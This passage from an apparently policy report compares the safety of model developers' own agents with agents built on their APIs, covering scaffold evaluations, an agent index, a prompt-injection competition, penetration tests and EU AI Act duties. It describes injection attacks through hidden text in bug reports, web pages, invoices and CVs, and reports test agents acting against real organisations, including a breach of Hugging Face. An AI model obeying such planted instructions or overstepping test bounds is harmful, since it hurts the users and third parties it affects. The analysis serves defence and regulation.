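METR's comparison also supports this reply. METR measured the time horizon of two models, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an agent can complete at a given success rate. It found no clear difference between its own scaffold and Claude Code or Codex, although *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a LessWrong post, had argued that METR's scaffold was almost certainly worse. When METR resampled its results, Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in METR's simple scaffold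 50.7% of the time, and GPT-5 did better in Codex only 14.5% of the time. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code hardly changed the result.

But this does not rule out a customer building a better scaffold. METR compared general coding agents designed for people who check in on the work, while Land and Microsoft each built a scaffold for one type of problem. METR also thought that GPT-5-Codex, a model made for Codex, might gain more from it, though probably not enough to double the time horizon. AISI calculates from METR's data that the horizon doubles about every four months, so a scaffold that doubled it would give its owner the next generation of agents a few months early.

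Some official figures are meant for comparing models over time, not for setting an upper bound on what they can do. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* caps the budget at 2.5 million tokens per task and uses a simple scaffold for this reason, and AISI says this understates what the models can do. When it raised the budget to 50 million tokens, its estimate of the best models' time horizon rose from about two hours to about 14 hours. AISI's simulated network attacks allow up to 100 million tokens, and it expects that models would do better with even more.

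Customers also have more time. Land spent several months on his system, and thousands of API customers can keep improving their scaffolds long after a release. A launch-day score therefore goes out of date unless the developer's framework requires retesting. Model updates also make scores out of date. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed both of AISI's simulated attacks, including one that no model had completed before.

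Customers can also combine models from rival companies, as Land did. Even thorough testing of GPT-5.2 alone would not show OpenAI what the model can do alongside Gemini and Claude. Land's judges and most of his attempts used GPT-5.2, so it would be hard to argue that another company was mostly responsible for the result.

Removing the filters makes an evaluation stricter, while a weak scaffold or a small budget makes it more lenient. There is no reason to expect these effects to cancel out. AISI's results may well exceed what most customers can achieve on tasks that a model normally refuses. The filters make little difference for work that looks legitimate, such as reading invoices or checking a company's own code for flaws, because the model has no reason to refuse it. The scaffold matters more for that kind of work.

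Permissive testing has dangers that limit how far evaluators can take it. In July 2026, agents in one of AISI's cyber tests took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. If evaluators respond by cutting off internet access, their tests will be safer but less representative of customers' agents.

The reply is weakest for approved customers. OpenAI and Anthropic both relax some restrictions for security firms they have vetted, and these are the customers most likely to build something like MDASH. Such a firm could face few refusals while using a specialised scaffold and a large budget, so a test that removes the filters but keeps a simple scaffold would underestimate what the firm's agent can do.

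## Checking finished agents from outside

Evaluators mostly test models in scaffolds they choose themselves. Researchers can also study the agents people use, by reading the agents' documentation, examining their traffic or attacking them. These studies show that most companies that build on someone else's model publish less about safety than OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do. They provide much weaker evidence that those companies' agents are less protected.

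### What the AI Agent Index records

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 agents, chosen from 95 candidates, as they stood on 31 December 2025. To qualify, an agent had to plan, choose tools and make changes outside the chat with little supervision. It also had to be open to the public and usable for general tasks without programming. Either the agent had to be popular, or its developer had to be prominent or worth at least $1 billion. The invoice agent from the small accounting-software firm would be too specialised to qualify, so the Index provides little information about agents like it.

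The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent. Eight of the fields covered safety, including sandboxing, internal test results, outside testing and known incidents. The researchers used only public information and ran no tests of their own. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but the researchers received substantive comments on only four agents.

The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety fields, though a safeguard may exist even where its field is blank. They also left out features of the underlying model, so tests that OpenAI ran on its model don't count toward an API customer's agent built on it. That is reasonable, because the customer's tools and permissions create risks that a test of the model would miss.

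Consumer agents tended to have built-in protections, while platforms where companies build their own agents left more of the choice to the customer. Seven of the 13 enterprise platforms described guardrails that customers could set up but did not describe a sandbox. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, requires approval of actions by default, but agents triggered by data changes can run without approval.

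### Sorting the agents by who trained the model

Staufer and colleagues' *2025 AI Agent Index* does not report separate results for model developers' agents and agents built on other companies' models. A partial recount is possible because the conference version names all 30 agents and, for several of its counts, lists the agents included. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google account for 10 agents and Chinese model developers for five. The other 15 come from companies that mostly rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini, though some of these companies, such as Microsoft, also train models.

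| Recorded in the Index | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (10 agents) | Chinese model developers (5) | Other companies (15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety tests specific to the agent | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Some outside testing, where the agent can be identified | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Known incident or reported vulnerability | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| No documented way to stop the agent | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Open-source scaffold | 2 | 2 | 3 |

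The three agents in the first row are ChatGPT agent, Codex and Claude Code. Staufer and colleagues add a fourth, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, which is not on the list of 30. Google sells it through its API. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page counts 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy and finds safety tests for only these four.

The second row corrects the paper's list of agents with outside testing, which names only Claude, ChatGPT and Codex. The Index's entry for OpenAI's ChatGPT agent also records biology tests by an outside firm, SecureBio, and the entry for Claude Code cites a benchmark from Gray Swan. The only agent in the last column is HubSpot's Breeze. An outside firm tested it for security flaws, but HubSpot published neither the method nor the results.

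Companies that train their own models are not always open about safety. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that trains its own model, had information in one, as did Manus, which builds on other companies' models.

The type of agent also distorts the comparison. Eleven of the 15 agents in the last column are enterprise platforms, compared with two of the 15 from model developers. Enterprise companies tend to document safety through data security certificates, which don't fill the fields on agent testing. Some of the gap may therefore come from the difference between business software and chat products, regardless of who trained the model.

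The incident counts are too small to show whether the two groups differ. Five of the 15 agents from other companies had a known problem, compared with three of the 15 from model developers. If the two groups were equally prone to problems, a difference at least this large would still occur about two times in three.

### What Anthropic can see of its customers' agents

A model developer has evidence that outside researchers lack, because its customers' agents send their requests through its servers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls from the public API. Claude judged each one from its context, including the system prompt and the conversation so far.

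By Claude's estimate, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a human approval step. A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible.

These figures are reassuring but rough. The researchers checked Claude's judgements by hand and found that it was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Anthropic therefore treats the estimate of human involvement as an upper bound. The estimate could also be too low, because a customer's staff may review an agent's work in a system that Anthropic can't see.

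People were less involved in more complex tasks. Claude detected a person in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks and 67% of calls on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows.

The 0.8% figure also makes irreversible actions look rarer than they would if Anthropic had counted whole jobs. If the invoice agent made 40 tool calls per invoice and the last one sent the money, every job would include an irreversible action, even though only 2.5% of the calls would be irreversible.

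Nearly half the calls came from software engineering, where people can usually test the result before they rely on it. Finance made up no more than a few per cent, so the averages are weak evidence about agents that handle money. Anthropic found agents trading cryptocurrency with little supervision, but it could not tell whether the trades were real. Many of the riskiest calls seemed to come from security tests.

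Anthropic knows much more about Claude Code, because it can link requests into complete sessions. It could therefore measure how long the agent worked before stopping. The median was about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Anthropic also found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

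Anthropic has no reliable way to link a customer's API requests to one another. If a customer's agent made a payment, Anthropic might see the call but not the earlier request in which the agent checked the account number. The study also gives no estimates for Claude Code comparable to the 80%, 73% and 0.8% figures, so it can't show whether customers' agents have fewer safeguards than Anthropic's own.

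### A public competition to attack agents

Even a complete count of safeguards would not show how well they work. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people tried to hijack agents running on 13 models. Gray Swan ran it with AISI, AISI's US counterpart and several model developers, and offered $40,000 in prizes.

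Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved an agent using tools such as email, 15 involved coding and eight involved computer use. In each, the attacker controlled one piece of outside material, such as a message or a web page. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it. This requirement is realistic because many users read only the last message. A program checked the action, and an AI judge scored the message.

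Of about 272,000 attempted attacks, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The total includes attacks that participants tried privately but did not submit for judgement. Of the 67,634 they submitted, 12.8% succeeded.

Attackers in the competition could read the conversation before the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, which is more help than they would normally have. But they had only one turn to succeed, so the results don't cover attacks that build up over several exchanges. Participants also chose which models to attack, although the organisers disguised the models' names to reduce bias.

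The scenarios simulated the agents' surroundings and did not test finished products with their own monitors and confirmation steps, so the results compare models. Attacks succeeded about 17 times as often against the worst model as against the best. Switching suppliers can help an API customer but won't remove the problem, because some attack strategies worked in 21 of the scenarios and on models from several companies.

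Gray Swan has repeated the competition with newer models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists rounds up to August 2026 and describes a separate three-week contest against the scaffolds of agents already in production. That contest could provide the missing comparison if it includes first-party and third-party agents running on the same model.

### Two penetration tests

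In a penetration test, a company authorises security specialists to attack its system and report what they find. In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues describe two such tests that their team at IBM Research ran in 2025 on proprietary agent products.

One product was a coding assistant that read bug reports on GitHub and proposed fixes. Its developer hosted the open models it ran on, so it resembled a third-party agent but had no API provider's checks to rely on. The testers showed that someone who could only file a bug report could influence the assistant's proposed changes and run their own commands on its server. The server was poorly isolated, and the testers could use it to reach copies of code from other projects that used the assistant.

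As safeguards, the assistant ran only commands on an approved list and worked only after a project's owner had asked it to examine a report. However, some approved commands could launch unapproved ones. The assistant's developers also treated the owner's request as consent to everything that followed, but the owner could not give meaningful consent because an attacker could hide instructions in a part of the report that GitHub did not display.

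The other product was a platform where users built and published their own agents. Its developers imposed few restrictions because they expected users to add safeguards before deploying an agent. But users could not fix the platform's own servers, where the testers found sensitive system information and data left over from earlier sessions. The model identified the code the testers requested as potentially unsafe, but still wrote and ran it.

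Eykholt and colleagues had the source code, which sped up their work, though they argue that a determined attacker could have learned much the same from outside. They report flaws but no success rates. The two products they tested came from one team's caseload, so they aren't a representative sample of third-party agents, and no first-party agent went through the same tests. Most of the flaws were in the scaffold and the environment, which API customers often build themselves. Most of the failures Anthropic disclosed were also in software it had written itself, so the problem isn't confined to smaller companies.

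### Incidents in deployed agents

Comet, Perplexity's browser agent, had flaws while it was on public release, whereas the coding assistant failed in an authorised test. In 2025 security researchers found that instructions on a malicious web page could take control of Comet, and that attackers could extract data from services the user had connected. Comet's entry in the AI Agent Index lists safeguards against prompt injection, but Staufer and colleagues found no sandbox, no published safety tests of the agent and no outside testing.

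In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that attackers had misused Claude Code, one of its first-party agents, in a cyber-espionage campaign. The sandbox listed in the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry mainly protects the user's own computer. It protects other people much less when the user is the attacker, because the attacker can approve the agent's requests and change its settings.

The Index counts both cases as incidents, but comparing them would not show which agent is safer. Researchers found a weakness in Comet that could harm its users, whereas people used Claude Code to harm others. Stronger defences against prompt injection would help with the weakness in Comet but do almost nothing to prevent the misuse of Claude Code.

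Even a long list of similar incidents would not show how often each agent fails without a count of how often people used it. Suppose one agent fails 10 times in a million tasks and another fails twice in 10,000. The first has five times as many failures, but the second is 20 times as likely to fail on a given task. The Index does not give usage totals for the incidents it lists.

Reporting also differs between first-party and third-party agents. Researchers have more reason to examine a famous product, and a model developer that monitors its own agent may discover misuse that a small firm would miss. Because Anthropic disclosed the campaign, it looks worse in a list of incidents than a company that never looked for misuse.

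### What a fair comparison would hold constant

A fair test would run a first-party and a third-party agent on the same version of the same model, with the same settings. This can be hard to arrange because a buyer can't always choose the model inside a finished product.

Both agents would also need the same task and permissions. For the wholesaler, that could mean paying the same invoices from identical test accounts. Testers should record how much legitimate work each agent completes. They should leave each agent's own monitors, confirmation steps and payment limits in place, since the test is meant to compare them. If a person has to approve payments, both agents should have the same clerk or the same fixed approval rules.

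The attacker must have the same knowledge, time and number of attempts against each agent. The attacker must also be free to adapt to each one, because reusing attacks developed against one agent would make the other look more secure.

Testing one matched pair would still reveal little about third-party agents in general. Their developers range from a careful firm that keeps a list of approved accounts to someone who copied a sample agent loop, so researchers would need to test many agents, preferably chosen at random. They would also need roughly 1,100 independent attacks on each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 2% and 4%.

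The wholesaler could still run a small version of the test before buying, with 30 doctored invoices for each agent. If none of the attacks worked on one agent, at least six would have to work on the other before chance became an unlikely explanation for the difference.

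## Dividing the duties under the EU AI Act

A wholesaler that can't run its own tests can still check what the law requires of each supplier. In the European Union, most of these requirements are in the AI Act, a 2024 law that also binds foreign companies that sell AI there. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended it in July 2026. The Act assigns duties by role and has no category for agents. Model developers and API customers usually have different roles.

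### Roles under the Act

The Act treats a model and an AI system as separate things. Adding an interface to a model is usually enough to make a system, so an agent normally counts as a system with a model inside it. Four roles matter here:

- The provider of a general-purpose AI model develops a model that can do a wide range of tasks and places it on the EU market under its own name.
- The provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk has extra duties, because the model is among the most capable and could cause harm on a large scale. The Act presumes such capabilities in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), and the European Commission can designate others.
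- The provider of an AI system develops a system, or has someone develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name.
- The deployer uses a system under its own authority for professional purposes.

*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out that a general-purpose model does not have to be one of the most advanced. A firm that builds on a less advanced model therefore usually still has an upstream model provider.

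OpenAI holds the first three roles when it sells ChatGPT Work, because it trained the model and built the agent. The software firm behind the second invoice agent normally holds only the third. The wholesaler is the deployer in both versions. If the wholesaler built an agent on the API for its own staff, it would be both provider and deployer of that system.

A developer places a model on the market by offering it through an API or by selling a product that contains it. A developer that sells such a product therefore can't postpone the duties attached to the model by withholding it from API customers.

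| | Model developer's finished agent | Software firm's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of the model | Model developer | Model developer |
| Provider of the system | Model developer | Software firm |
| Deployer | Wholesaler | Wholesaler |
| Who supervises the model | AI Office | AI Office |
| Who supervises the system's provider | AI Office, with exceptions | National authority, as a rule |
| Who supervises the deployer | National authority | National authority |

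The AI Office is the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on models.

### What the model developer owes

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to give firms that build on those models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties. An annex lists the minimum information, including the tasks the model is meant for, the kinds of system it can go into, the acceptable use policy and the technical means of integration.

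The annex does not include test results. Providers of systemic-risk models must record their evaluations and adversarial tests, but in a separate file for the AI Office. The software firm therefore has no clear right to know how often attacks succeed against the model in a set-up like its own, which is the figure it most needs. It could argue that it can't understand the model's limits without that figure.

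The firm can request information from the model's provider under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code published in July 2025 that explains how providers can meet their duties. Companies that sign its transparency chapter commit to answering a customer's request for necessary information within 14 days, except in unusual circumstances, though they can protect trade secrets. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Arab48 (2026), an Arabic-language news site.

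Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, including through adversarial tests; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model against theft and tampering. The code requires signatories to consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A fraudulent invoice that costs one wholesaler €20,000 is not a systemic risk, so Article 55 gives the clerk little direct protection.

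### What the code requires on elicitation

For systemic risks, the code requires state-of-the-art elicitation. Signatories must adjust prompts, tools, scaffolds and computing budgets so that a test doesn't understate what the model can do. Their elicitation must at least match the efforts of people who might misuse the model. It must also match the setting in which the signatories expect people to use the model, including equivalent scaffolds and tools.

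To work out that setting, a signatory has to consider the systems planned for the new model. It also has to consider existing systems that use similar models, if it knows about them and can't rule out a similar use of its own model.

This comes close to requiring model developers to test what customers can build. Microsoft has published results for MDASH, its cyber scaffold, so OpenAI could hardly ignore such designs when it evaluates its next model's hacking ability. But a signatory doesn't have to reproduce a private scaffold it doesn't know about, and testing the model with equivalent tools is not the same as testing the customer's finished agent.

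The code's safety margin covers some of what remains. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that when a provider decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must allow for uncertainty, later improvements in capability and the limits of its tests and safeguards. That should include scaffolds that customers develop after launch, although the code does not set a margin in percentage points. If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must restrict the model or not release it.

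The code is less specific about safeguards for customers. Its examples include opening an API to vetted users first, giving others tools to reduce risk, and providing ways to identify agents. A signatory can choose other measures if they work, so the code doesn't oblige OpenAI to give API customers the monitors it uses in its own products.

The final text of the Omnibus states in a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, that codes like this one do not grant a presumption of conformity. Such a presumption would mean that a regulator has to start by assuming that the provider obeys the law. The recital contradicts Gardhouse and colleagues, who write that complying with the code creates this presumption. Providers can still rely on a code that the Commission has found adequate to show how they comply.

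These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, though providers of models already on the market at that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Later that month, it asked companies for information about their safety and security measures, and by October it was reviewing replies from more than 30, according to Arab48. The requests did not establish that anyone had broken the rules.

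### When a customer becomes a model provider

An API customer that changes the model itself can take on some of the model developer's duties. Under the main test in the Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, a customer becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

If the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, the customer would have to use more than 10^25 FLOP on further training. A fine-tuning run, which adjusts a trained model with new examples, might take 10^21 FLOP, one ten-thousandth of that amount. If the customer can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines set the limit at a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. Very few API customers will come near either limit.

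Adding a scaffold does not count under this test because it involves no training of the model. Johan Land's scaffold raised GPT-5.2's puzzle score by 20 points without making him the provider of a model. The test also misses small changes with large effects, such as a fine-tuning run that uses little compute but removes a model's refusals. The Commission calls the threshold indicative and may revise it, but compute is a poor measure of how much more dangerous an agent has become.

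A firm can also become a model's provider without doing any training. Under the guidelines, this happens when the developer has clearly excluded the model from the EU market but the firm puts it into a system and sells that system there anyway.

### Duties attached to the agent

Article 50 requires the provider of a system that interacts directly with people to make sure they know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. The provider must also mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect their origin, with exceptions for tasks such as routine editing. Deployers must label deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest. The article has applied since 2 August 2026, though providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to introduce the marking.

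The first two duties fall on the model developer for its own agent and on the API customer for an agent built on the API. The Commission published its final guidelines on Article 50 in November. Jones Walker's *Label Me This* (2026) notes that, under these guidelines, a deployer takes responsibility for deciding whether and how to use a system, and does not need technical control of it. An employer that takes this responsibility is a deployer even if the software firm runs the servers.

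Most of the Act's heavier duties apply only to high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a certain kind of regulated product or a safety component of one, or if it is meant for a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as education, employment or credit scoring. The provider must manage risks throughout the system's life, document the system, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

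The Omnibus postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. Systems on the market by then remain exempt until their design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. This exemption may not last long for agents, because developers often replace the model inside them. The Omnibus leaves open whether a new model counts as a significant change of design.

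For most ordinary agents, the Act does not prescribe a sandbox, an injection monitor or a confirmation step. But since 2 December 2026, the Act, as amended by the Omnibus, has banned systems that foreseeably generate intimate images without consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless they have reasonable and adequate safeguards. The recitals suggest refusal training, classifiers, usage restrictions and abuse detection. An API customer that sells an image-making agent must meet this test for its own system, even if the model developer's product already meets it.

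### When responsibility passes to someone else

Under the European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 25*, another company can become the provider of a high-risk system in three ways. It can put its own name on the system, modify it substantially, or change the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider then no longer has the provider's duties for that specific system, but must help the new provider. Under the Omnibus, this help consists of technical documentation, information about known limits and failures, and access for testing.

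The original provider can avoid the duty to help by clearly stating that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. This may discourage misuse, but a customer that ignores the restriction has to meet the provider's duties without the technical information it needs.

Firms that build on the API usually don't need this rule, because they use the model to create a new system and are its provider from the beginning. If the system is high-risk, a different paragraph of Article 25 requires the firm and the model developer to have a written agreement that specifies the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the firm needs to comply with the Act. The Omnibus added AI models to the list of supplies that require such an agreement and made breaches of both duties subject to fines.

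The opt-out applies only to the paragraph on changes of provider. A model developer that knowingly supplies a high-risk agent therefore can't use the opt-out to refuse an agreement, although it can forbid high-risk uses in its contract. This gives an API customer a stronger legal claim to help than someone who repurposes a finished agent. But a small firm has little power to negotiate with OpenAI or Google, and the Act doesn't require the agreement to include, for example, attack success rates.

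Hosted agent services are harder to classify. When OpenAI supplies the model and runs the agent loop, a customer could argue that it has received a nearly complete system, while OpenAI could argue that it supplied components. The classification affects which part of Article 25 applies.

### Who supervises which agent

The amended Article 75 distinguishes first-party from third-party agents. It makes the AI Office solely responsible for supervising AI systems built by the model's own provider or by a company in the same group. National authorities supervise most other systems.

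National authorities still supervise first-party systems related to regulated products, critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, as well as some systems provided by police, border authorities and financial institutions. These exceptions do not include employment. The AI Office also supervises any system built into a platform or search engine that the EU has designated as very large, regardless of who trained the model.

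The AI Office supervises the provider, but it supervises a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the provider's group. If the wholesaler's clerk misuses ChatGPT Work, the AI Office supervises OpenAI and a national authority supervises the wholesaler. If the clerk misuses the software firm's agent, the national authority supervises both the firm and the wholesaler, while the AI Office supervises the model.

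This arrangement lets the AI Office examine both the model and the scaffold of a first-party agent to see whether one or both failed. A national authority investigating a third-party agent can examine the scaffold but may have to ask the AI Office for information about the model. The national authority could also interpret a rule differently for the software firm than the AI Office does for OpenAI's competing product.

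National authorities can't act alone against a first-party provider that the AI Office supervises. An authority that suspects a breach can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will. An agent could make many bad payments in that time, although the AI Office can act sooner and on its own initiative. Its powers include demanding access to a system, inspecting offices and imposing fines.

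The AI Office may be limited more by its staffing than by its powers. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July. The Omnibus requires the Commission to give the AI Office adequate resources but doesn't specify a number.

### The invoice agent

Paying suppliers is not one of the uses in Annex III, so the software firm's invoice agent is probably not high-risk. The firm must make sure people know they are dealing with AI, for instance if the agent emails a supplier about a missing order number. It may also have to mark the agent's text as AI-generated. The firm and the wholesaler must both support AI literacy among the staff who work with the agent, which could include showing the clerk what a fraudulent change of account looks like.

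The Act does not require the list of approved accounts, the clerk's confirmation or a check for hidden text. The model developer has to document its model and deal with systemic risks, but neither duty is likely to stop this fraud. Someone may still have to pay for the loss under a contract or another law.

Under the Act, first-party and third-party agents differ mainly in who counts as the provider of the AI system. If OpenAI built the agent, it would have to meet the transparency duties itself, under the AI Office's supervision. Its product would also come with more safeguards than an agent built on the API alone, though not because of the Act.

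However, a general-purpose product could count as high-risk even if this customer uses it only to pay invoices. The Commission's May 2026 draft guidelines on high-risk systems, as Gardhouse and colleagues describe them, treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, contracts and terms. A disclaimer is not enough if the provider's other material indicates that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. A narrow invoice agent avoids this problem because its purpose is clear.

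### The same agent, screening job applicants

If the software firm adapts its agent to read job applications, rank the applicants and draft rejections, the agent would fall under Annex III, which includes systems that filter applications or evaluate candidates. The Act exempts some narrow or preparatory tasks, but not if the system profiles people, and ranking applicants by their personal records almost certainly counts as profiling. AAIF's *The EU AI Act and the New Rules for Building AI Agents* gives a similar example, in which a document summariser's legal position changes when someone connects it to hiring records and asks it to rank applicants, even though the model stays the same.

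From December 2027, the firm would have all the duties of a provider. It would have to design the agent so that a recruiter can understand, override and stop it, and to state the agent's accuracy in the instructions. For employment systems, the provider normally checks its own compliance, without an outside certification body. The employer would have to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, keep the agent's logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it uses the agent.

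An applicant could hide an instruction in their CV, in white text, telling the agent to rank them first. This is the invoice attack with a different aim. The Act requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their output, so the firm would have a legal duty to deal with this attack, although it had no such duty under the Act for the invoice attack.

The firm probably couldn't escape these duties by splitting the work among several agents. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the draft guidelines cover interconnected and agentic systems whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. One agent could extract work histories, another could score them and a third could write the emails, but together they would still screen applicants.

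If the wholesaler uses a finished general-purpose agent for the same job, the result depends on what the model developer has excluded:

- If the developer has clearly excluded high-risk uses, the wholesaler may become the provider by changing the agent's purpose. A company whose only technical work was to write a prompt would then have to assess and document the whole system, and the developer would not have to help.
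- If the developer has not excluded them, the draft guidelines would make its product high-risk from the start. The developer would keep the provider's duties, the AI Office would supervise it and the wholesaler would remain a deployer.

OpenAI and Anthropic may find it hard to claim a clear exclusion, because their usage policies allow some high-stakes uses in employment if a person reviews the work. A regulator could read that as evidence that the companies expect such uses. The guidelines are still a draft, so the Commission could change the test.

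### Gaps that scholars find, and the Commission's answer

Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes a fairly stable product, risks that a provider can assess before release, and responsibilities that fit distinct roles. Agents don't fit these assumptions well. A model developer can't foresee every combination of tools and permissions, and the API customer that chooses them may not know how the model will behave. The amended Article 25 helps with high-risk systems, but it gives the invoice firm nothing beyond the general documentation.

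Gardhouse and colleagues also doubt that accuracy is the right measure for many agents. There may be no single correct way to allocate housing assistance or choose among qualified applicants, whereas an image classifier can be right or wrong about a photograph. A provider could declare a high accuracy score for extracting work histories even if its agent made poor hiring recommendations. Robustness is closer to what a buyer wants to know, though Gardhouse and colleagues consider it difficult to achieve.

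Hacker and Holweg, in *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, want to shift oversight to the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates agents, tools and outside systems. This would direct attention to the API customer's own work and fit the evidence that scaffolds can change both what a model can do and how well it resists attack. But regulators would have to find and inspect thousands of scaffolds, many of them private and frequently revised. They would also still need to oversee the model, because a flaw there affects every customer.

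The Act's roles may also be too simple for the companies involved. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the European think tank CERRE, finds that real supply chains are far more complex and changeable than the roles in the law. In Amazon Bedrock Managed Agents, for example, OpenAI, AWS and the customer each control part of the agent.

The European Commission considers agents to be covered by the existing rules. Its *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and counts as an AI system, so the rules for both apply. Autonomy and access to tools can also count towards designating a model as having systemic risk. The Commission calls its views preliminary, and the AI Office has invited bids for work on evaluating the safety and security of agents.

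This is a good answer to the claim that agents fall outside the Act, although MLex's *EU Commission's preliminary views on AI agents raise legal applicability question* reports that the Commission's views have prompted questions about whether agents always qualify as AI systems. It is weaker on the complaint about who has to do what, because the Act plainly covers the invoice agent but requires almost none of the safeguards that would protect the wholesaler's money.

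In December 2025 the Commission said it would develop guidelines on value-chain responsibilities during 2026. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that these guidelines and guidance on substantial modification were still in development. Both would matter to a firm that changes the model or tools in its agent every few months.

The Commission has since proposed a rule that deals with confirmations directly, published on 11 November and described in William Fry's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026). Companies that offer consumers an agent able to make contracts would have to let them choose when the agent asks for confirmation. A consumer could require confirmation for every contract, only for some, such as those above a certain price, or for none. The duty would fall on whoever offers the agent, regardless of who trained the model. The European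 Parliament and the Council have not yet agreed on the proposal, and it would not help the wholesaler, which is not a consumer.

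## Testing whether safety frameworks treat the two cases consistently

Model developers have duties under the AI Act, and have also made promises in their safety frameworks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes such frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU.

A framework can be consistent without requiring the same safeguards on every agent. An API customer doesn't need ChatGPT's password form if it has another way to hide the password from the model. What should match is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Four tests help to judge this:

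1. Does the framework's scope include customers' agents as well as the developer's own?
2. Do the developer's evaluations represent both?
3. Do the required safeguards operate on both routes?
4. Does a new scaffold or permission trigger a reassessment on both?

### The versions in force

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated "High" could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before releasing it. A "Critical" model could create a new kind of threat, so OpenAI promises safeguards during development too. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

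OpenAI is rewriting this framework. Constantin (2026) reported the plan on 18 August in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, as did Axios in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the July breach, agents in one of OpenAI's cyber evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

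OpenAI does not seem to have published the new version. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which announced the Critical rating on 1 September, still linked to the April 2025 update. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, said the company was working on a framework for its safety cases, but that work concerns training.

In Version 2, OpenAI promises to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. It also says that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and explained in its September announcement which safeguards it had added, so it may have kept the first promise in substance. But the published framework still has no Critical standard that outsiders could use to check Astra's safeguards on either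 route.

Anthropic describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026; current version 3.4, effective 8 July) as a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026; current version 3.1, published 17 April) covers severe risks from the most capable models. Neither company presents its framework as a guide to everyday fraud or mistakes.

### Scope

Section 3.2 of OpenAI's framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless an existing report on safeguards already deals with the risks. OpenAI gives four examples:

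- every frontier model that it plans to release
- any "agentic system" that substantially advances what AI can do, including significant agents that only OpenAI's staff use
- any significant change in deployment conditions that makes an earlier report no longer reasonably applicable, such as allowing fine-tuning, releasing the weights or adding significant features
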